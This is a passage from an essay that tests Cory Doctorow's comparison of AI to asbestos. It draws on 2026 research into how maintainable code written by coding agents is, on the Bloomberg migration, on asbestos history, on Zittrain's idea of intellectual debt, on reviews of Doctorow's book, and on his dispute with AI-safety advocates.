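If the AI companies survive, AI will do much of the maintenance, including on code it wrote. In *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took 100 sequences of three real changes from 50 software projects. An agent attempted each later change in a sequence twice, starting once from the human developers' earlier work and once from its own. It succeeded 5.6 percentage points less often when it started from its own.

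The disadvantage came mostly from mistakes that the agents had left behind, rather than from badly organised code. Two-thirds of the versions they had built themselves already failed a test of an earlier task. The disadvantage disappeared where the code passed all the earlier tests and the next task still needed doing. That is encouraging for a company with thorough tests, but the agents never saw the tests that exposed their errors, and a company may not have a test for every requirement. The projects were also small, with a median of 1,744 lines.

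*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) is a harsher benchmark in which agents had to build 36 programs and then extend each one several times, again without seeing the tests. In 77% of runs, complexity became more concentrated in a few overgrown parts of the program. The agents' code was 2.3 times as verbose as that of 473 open-source projects. Asking for cleaner code improved the agents' initial code but did not slow its decline.

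Newer models write more concisely, but they have barely improved at this kind of work. On the leaderboard at Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completes 16.3% of the stages with all earlier requirements still working, compared with 14.8% for GPT-5.5, the best result in the original paper. Astra's code has half the share of redundant lines that GPT-5.5's had (16% against 32%), but more of its complexity is in overgrown parts (56% against 49%). The scoring is strict, since one missed detail at the start can make every later stage fail.

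These results bear on Doctorow's claim that AI "does not, and cannot have" a wide context. An agent can work on a program too large for its context window by searching the files, running the program and reading the results. But larger projects are still harder. *Hybrid LLM–Deterministic Pipelines for Enterprise-Scale Code Migration at Bloomberg* (Corchero, Williams and colleagues, 2026) cites a benchmark on which success fell from 91.3% for projects under 10,000 lines to 15.3% for those over 50,000. On a test of senior-level engineering listed in Snorkel AI's *Agentic Coding Leaderboards*, the best model, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, produced correct and well-judged solutions 39.3% of the time.

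Doctorow is therefore right that current models struggle with large systems, but "cannot" is too strong. He is also right that knowledge outside the code matters, but a model can use that knowledge if somebody records it. At Bloomberg, the financial-data company, the model needed facts that were missing from the code, such as which versions of other software were running. Engineers collected these facts from operating records and gave them to the model. Corchero and colleagues report that as the models improved, the main limit became the precision of the company's documentation.

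### Errors that nobody has found yet

Most of this evidence covers months, while Doctorow predicts trouble for generations. A count of reversed changes would have missed the Kansas fault, which did no harm until other people built new services on the same software. He and colleagues acknowledge that their measures do not capture defects, incidents or maintainability. The problem is common in this research. *Factors Influencing the Quality of AI-Generated Code*, a 2026 review, had to rely mostly on automated scans of code because few researchers had measured how much work the code later took to maintain.

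People are also checking less code. At the company that doubled its output, the share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. By the end, AI reviewers covered 84% of pull requests. The pattern is less clear in AI developers' public repositories, where *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that the share of changes people reviewed was typically about eight percentage points lower for AI-written changes than for others, but the gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor.

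Even careful reviewers can miss bugs. *Faulty Towers, vibe sickness, and the vibe bobsled*, by the programmer Christine Lemmer-Webber (2026), describes an experiment in which two researchers hid three bugs in about 100 lines of voting-machine code. Expert reviewers knew which lines to search and spent a total of about 20 hours on them, but none found the hardest bug. Lemmer-Webber argues that people cannot review AI's output as fast as it arrives, and that they will come to depend on AI to explain systems no human understands. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) quotes Florian Herrengt's description of a team in that situation. The team has failed four times to fix a bug with AI, and the person responsible for the feature has to ask Claude where the feature gets its data.

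That is the strongest case for Doctorow's comparison, because a company that doesn't understand its software can't easily tell what is wrong with it. But the evidence consists of anecdotes and a small experiment with human-written code. Nobody has yet measured how many companies don't understand their software.

### Better habits, and AI as the repairer

The World of Weird Things post *cory doctorow stumbles into the paradox of code* replies that good code is an asset because it does the work people need. It blames an industry that rewards speed and quantity, and calls for tools built to last 18 years instead of 18 months. The disagreement is partly about wording, since Doctorow already counts a program's abilities as an asset. Both writers distrust AI code that nobody competent has checked, and both accept AI's help with routine work supervised by a professional. The post's most useful point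 is that managers can choose how much technical debt to take on. But even well-built code needs repair when the world changes, so good habits would reduce maintenance without eliminating it.

AI might also remove some of the unmaintainable code. Doctorow considered this when a Microsoft executive proposed using AI to rewrite all of the company's code. He agreed that the old code needed rewriting but said that AI would only create new technical debt. In the same post he used Bloomberg as an example of a company tied to ageing technology, and Bloomberg has since supplied some of the best evidence on whether AI can help.

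Bloomberg's engineers set out to use AI to help move about 8,600 code repositories off old internal tools, which was worthwhile but rarely urgent enough to take priority over new features. They gave the model a narrow part of each migration and checked the results with conventional software. When a check failed, the system sent the errors back to the model for up to three more attempts. Between January and April 2026 the system produced 2,333 pull requests, and by the end of June the company's teams had accepted 729 of them. The engineers estimated that this saved well over a thousand working days.

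The results depended heavily on how much the system could check for itself. Teams accepted 34.2% of the changes in a project where it could build each program and run its tests. They accepted 10.5% in another, where some mistakes would appear only once the program was in use. The teams that owned the code made no decision on most of the remaining changes, because they still had to review, test and install them.

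These were changes to how programs are built and packaged, which is easier than rewriting what they do. But they show that AI can reduce old technical debt as well as add to it, at least where engineers control the checking. Corchero and colleagues made it a rule to let the model do more of the writing as it improved, but not to let it do any of the verification.

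## How far AI resembles asbestos, and how the comparison was received

Builders used asbestos in many construction materials, as insulation and as a fire retardant, because its fibres are strong and resist heat, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Asbestos*. Breathing the fibres can scar the lungs and cause lung cancer or mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen. Symptoms usually take decades to appear. Most people who fell ill had worked with asbestos, but some had only lived with a worker who brought the dust home on their clothes.

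Manufacturers knew about the danger long before they stopped selling asbestos. By 1930 British government inspectors had shown that asbestos dust scarred textile workers' lungs. In 1935 the president of Raybestos-Manhattan, an American manufacturer, wrote to a lawyer at its rival Johns-Manville that the less said about asbestos, the better. Lawsuits drove Johns-Manville into bankruptcy in 1982. The RAND Corporation, a research institute, estimated that 730,000 Americans had filed claims by the end of 2002. Companies and their insurers had spent about $70 billion on the litigation, and less than half of that reached the claimants.

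Owners often leave asbestos where it is. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission tells householders to leave material in good condition alone, because disturbing it may create a hazard where none existed. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), gives similar advice in *A comprehensive guide to Managing Asbestos in premises* and requires a licence for most work on the material. Professional removal carries risks too. HSE told Parliament in *Written evidence from the Health and Safety Executive* that its research had found airborne fibres even where licensed contractors used good control techniques.

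But a parliamentary committee pointed out in *The Health and Safety Executives Approach to Asbestos Management* that the buildings will not last forever, so owners cannot wait indefinitely for the material to decay. The committee proposed clearing asbestos from public and commercial buildings within 40 years. Britain banned asbestos in 1999, so Doctorow is not exaggerating about asbestos when he says that people will be digging for generations.

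### Zittrain's earlier comparison

Jonathan Zittrain, the Harvard law professor, compared AI to asbestos more than five years before Doctorow did. He was speaking in June 2019 at a Harvard Medical School conference in Boston, which the Berkman Klein Center's *Will artificial intelligence replace doctors?* identifies as that year's Precision Medicine meeting. He said machine learning was everywhere "even though at no point did you explicitly install it". Pearson's *Some experts are seriously wary of AI in healthcare* reports that he also said it might have hidden bad effects that people would regret once it was too hard to remove.

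Doctorow's fullest version of the comparison appeared in Gizmodo in August 2020, and the Berkman Klein Center's *Are We Already Living in a Tech Dystopia?* reproduces it. He said that companies build machine learning into other products, so people don't know they are using it. He argued that it spreads because "it seems to work so well" and because nobody looks after the public interest when companies add it. He said it is then hard to find, let alone remove, and could cause deep injury now or later.

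Zittrain has usually described the harm as conditional. In November 2020, in Harvard Gazette's *AI revolution in medicine*, he said that AI in health care could resemble asbestos if people did it wrong. Three years later, in The Harvard Crimson's *Fifteen Questions*, he called AI "extremely useful" and said that products containing AI would be very hard to retrofit "if it turns out there's some big regret or problem". He added that he was speaking as an optimist.

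The comparison is part of Zittrain's broader argument about what he calls intellectual debt, which people take on when they use an answer without knowing why it is right. *Intellectual Debt*, a book chapter based on an essay from 2019, starts with medicines. Chemists discovered aspirin in 1897, but nobody explained how it worked until 1995. Patients were right to take it in the meantime. He thinks machine learning will spread this practice to a vast number of other fields, because it finds patterns that predict well without offering a theory of why they hold.

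One danger is that nobody can tell how an unexplained system will handle an unusual case. Students at MIT altered the pixels of a cat photograph in a way people couldn't see, and Google's software classified it as guacamole with complete certainty. Zittrain then compares machine learning to asbestos. He expects people to be so impressed by its accurate predictions that they build it into larger systems and forget about it, while dismissing the human judges who could have checked its answers.

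Another danger arises when systems interact. In 2011 a biologist found a used book about flies on Amazon for more than $1.7 million. One seller always set its price at 99.83% of a rival's, while the rival always charged 127.059% of the first seller's price. Each round of adjustments multiplied the price by about 1.27 (0.9983 × 1.27059), enough to take a $100 book past $1.7 million in 41 rounds. Each rule was reasonable on its own, and neither used machine learning. Zittrain expects thousands of machine-learning systems to interact in ways that are much harder to untangle.

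He also fears that research will move from explanations towards answers, many of them held by private companies. He proposes a public "balance sheet" of intellectual debt that records where people rely on unexplained models, and he would give researchers access to some of the hidden data and algorithms. Finally, he worries about AI that "gets it right" so reliably that people cannot do without it.

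Zittrain's worry is almost the opposite of Doctorow's. Zittrain describes AI as spreading because it is useful, and it may or may not turn out to be harmful, while Doctorow is sure that it is harmful and says it spreads because salesmen mislead employers about it. Both men expect institutions to lose the staff who could have caught AI's mistakes.

There is no evidence that Doctorow took the image from Zittrain, though he has links with Zittrain's circle. In September 2026 he spoke at the Berkman Klein Center, the internet research centre that Zittrain co-founded, and Larkin described him as a longtime comrade in the centre's founding cause. But Doctorow had used the image for old software in 2021, and asbestos is a familiar enough example of a hidden hazard for two people to think of it separately.

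### Testing the comparison

Asbestos did resist fire, so it resembles Zittrain's AI more than Doctorow's. A fireproofing material that burned would be a closer match for software that cannot do the job, but builders would soon have stopped buying it. Builders put asbestos in so many walls because they could easily see its benefit but not its harm. The Swedish breast-screening trial suggests that some AI will spread for the same reason. The sepsis program shows that bad software can also spread, at least where its buyers cannot see it failing.

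AI can be as hard to spot as asbestos, which CPSC says can be positively identified only with a special microscope. Zittrain told the Crimson that when he chats with an airline's agent online, he doesn't know what mixture of person and software is answering. In the Seattle speech, Doctorow described AI's coding errors as "statistically indistinguishable from working code". But an employer knows whom it has dismissed, and companies often want people to notice their AI. Front Porch Republic's *LLMs as the Worst of Both Worlds* (2026), a review of Doctorow's book, describes his account of firms that add AI to an existing product and then cite the product's users as proof of demand.

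The long delay is harder to test. Dismissed workers are harmed immediately, but chatbots have been in wide use only since late 2022, so nobody could yet have observed a harm that takes decades to emerge. Any delay would also have a different cause from that of asbestos disease, which develops slowly inside the body. A fault in software may cause no harm until somebody builds on it, as happened with the default location in Kansas.

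The comparison is weakest on permanence. Asbestos stays in the wall after its manufacturer goes bankrupt, but most companies use AI models over the internet, and a model's owner can switch it off in an afternoon. Doctorow relies on this when he predicts that the models will disappear. He then says that people will be excavating AI for a generation, but if the models do disappear, what people excavate must be something other than the AI.

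The version of the comparison in the January 2026 post, where the asbestos is code, works better than the more famous one about jobs. Code stays in place after the model that wrote it has gone, other systems come to depend on it, and somebody has to find the bad parts before replacing them. Lost workers leave a gap rather than a contaminant. A shortage of radiologists hurts patients, but hospitals have to fix it by training new ones, because there is nothing to remove.

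Like asbestos, code is also risky to disturb. Zittrain recounts that after the Royal Bank of Scotland applied a routine patch to its payment software in 2012, millions of customers could not withdraw money or make payments, and one man spent a weekend in jail because he could not post bail. Banks still run software written in COBOL, a programming language from the 1960s, partly because replacing it can cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Leaving old code alone is often sensible, as it is with asbestos in good condition, but not for as long, because even untouched code needs upkeep.

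Asbestos regulation offers a precedent for Zittrain's AI balance sheet. HSE notes that Britain introduced a legal duty to manage asbestos in 2002, and owners who leave it in place must record where it is. A company that kept a similar record of which code a model had written, and which decisions relied on one, would at least know where to look for problems later.

Doctorow's case against AI's sellers is less well documented than the case against the asbestos industry. He told Salon that investors may not believe AI can do people's jobs either, and that they need only sell their shares before the companies collapse. He is inferring their motives, without evidence comparable to the 1935 letter. Some AI companies also publish their products' failures, as OpenAI did with its research agents.

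Doctorow expects the crash to hurt bystanders, including people whose retirement savings are in index funds, according to *Who serves whom?*, a review from the Institute of Current World Affairs. Those people would have more trouble getting compensation than asbestos victims did. Mesothelioma is so closely tied to asbestos that the diagnosis is evidence of exposure. No such evidence would link a recession, or a job that nobody can do any more, to a particular software company.

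Many countries banned asbestos, but Doctorow told Salon that he saw no need for a moratorium on AI and that there was nothing immoral about the technology itself. He thought that treating AI as uniquely wicked helped its promoters by making it seem extraordinary.

### Who took up the phrase

Doctorow's September 2025 sentence appealed first to people who already shared his doubts. Chris Ferdinandi, a web developer who had for years called JavaScript "the CO2 of the web", adapted it for the headline of *AI is the asbestos of the web*, on Go Make Things. He quoted Doctorow at length and was "blown away" by how accurate the description was, but he did not explain what the asbestos in a website would be. Wilkins's *Cory Doctorow Says the AI Industry Is About to Collapse*, on the technology site Futurism, ended a warning about the stock market with the sentence. The Guardian put the comparison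 in the summary line of Doctorow's January essay, where it introduced an attack on monopolists. The comparison was applied to web development, finance and antitrust within about four months, which suggests that readers took it as a general expression of alarm.

Reviewers of Doctorow's 2026 book, *The Reverse Centaur's Guide to Life After AI*, were more interested in the reverse centaur than in asbestos. Front Porch Republic, ICWA and Ethics Unwrapped, a business-ethics site at the University of Texas, all discuss the book without mentioning asbestos. Most reviewers liked it. Kirkus Reviews called it "eye-opening". According to AInauten's *The Reverse Centaur's Guide to Life After AI by Cory Doctorow review*, Dorian Lynskey of the Guardian found it an angry and entertaining polemic about economics rather than a simple attack on technology.

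A former official at the US Department of Veterans Affairs praised the book in Quillette's *The Modern Mythology of AI* (2026). The reviewer had helped launch Blue Button, a service that let veterans download their own health records, and cited it as a technology that helped millions of people and harmed nobody. In the reviewer's summary of Doctorow's view, large language models, by contrast, mainly benefit a small group of investors and insiders. The reviewer adds that some businesses have already rehired workers they had dismissed, a point the essay on neonvagabond.xyz also made against Doctorow.

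Critics mostly objected to what Doctorow had left out. Anna Gielas, who reviewed the book for ICWA, found the diagnosis compelling but the advice thin, and wished he had looked beyond the United States to German works councils or Nordic sectoral bargaining. Ethics Unwrapped recommended the book as an introduction but said it settled none of the debates about AI's profitability or effect on jobs.

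Joshua Pauling, writing in Front Porch Republic, agreed with most of the book but wanted Doctorow to "show his work". He was also more worried than Doctorow about AI that people choose to use. Doctorow suggests that artists could hand their drudgery to AI, and Pauling asked whether some of their creativity depends on that drudgery. He also thought Doctorow naïve about chatbot therapy. Pauling fears that people will become attached to AI because it is good at pleasing them, which is closer to Zittrain's concern.

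Scholars, trade unions and policymakers seem to have made little use of Doctorow's asbestos comparison. The nearest academic example is the Cursor study by Hao He and colleagues, which cites his January post. The two longest replies to his arguments are on blogs, neonvagabond.xyz and World of Weird Things. Zittrain's version reached a more official audience early on, when the Association of American Medical Colleges quoted it in an article about AI and doctors.

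### The dispute with AI safety

Shortly after the asbestos line in his Seattle speech, Doctorow dismissed "all that 'AI Safety' nonsense". He meant the fear that a superintelligent machine might turn everyone into paperclips, which comes from a well-known thought experiment about an AI that pursues a trivial goal at humanity's expense. He called the idea absurd on its face, arguing that adding words and computing power to a "word-guessing program" won't make it sentient, any more than breeding faster horses will produce a locomotive. He also said that AI bosses love such warnings because a product powerful enough to destroy the world sounds valuable. He thought that banning human extinction would not reduce investment in the industry, since no company expects to make money from it.

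Only the argument about horses bears on whether the danger exists. The bosses' enthusiasm might explain why the warnings get attention, but the warnings could still be true. If Doctorow is right about that enthusiasm, the AI industry is advertising the dangers of its product, whereas the asbestos industry hid the dangers of its own. His point about investment is doubtful too. To prevent superintelligence, a government would have to stop companies from training ever more capable models, which is the work investors are funding.

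In a Washington Monthly review, *Cory Doctorow Is Making Peace with AI*, Jain (2026) noted without complaint that Doctorow isn't "freaked out" about an existential threat. In July a reviewer on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many people concerned about AI risk write, criticized him for this. The reviewer was a fan who accepted most of the book's claims about present-day AI, but replied that a system doesn't have to be conscious to be dangerous. A virus isn't conscious, and perhaps a corporation isn't either, yet Doctorow has spent years documenting the harm corporations do. The reviewer, who disclosed using an AI model to help draft the technical part of the argument, said that steady improvement in AI didn't prove that catastrophe was coming, but that Doctorow needed to explain where the case for expecting one failed. Even a 1% chance would justify substantial precautions. Doctorow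 has compared this kind of reasoning to Pascal's wager, in which a large enough stake makes any probability worth acting on, but governments routinely plan for risks of about 1%.

The reviewer also thought that reverse centaurs belonged in the case for AI safety. If employers wear down their workers' skills and authority, fewer people will be able to oversee more capable systems later. Doctorow could accept this argument without believing in superintelligence.

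Doctorow has already accepted part of the argument about consciousness. His interviewer at Salon brought up a New Scientist report that Ukraine had tested drones that killed Russian soldiers without human input. Doctorow recalled growing up in the 1980s afraid that an automated system would mistake a flock of seagulls for missiles and start a nuclear war. He agreed that people would die if somebody put error-prone AI in charge of weapons and had it act too fast for anyone to review its decisions. He sees the nuclear weapons as the problem, rather than the AI. But in his own example, a machine with no mind or purpose could kill nearly everyone, so its lack of sentience doesn't make it safe.
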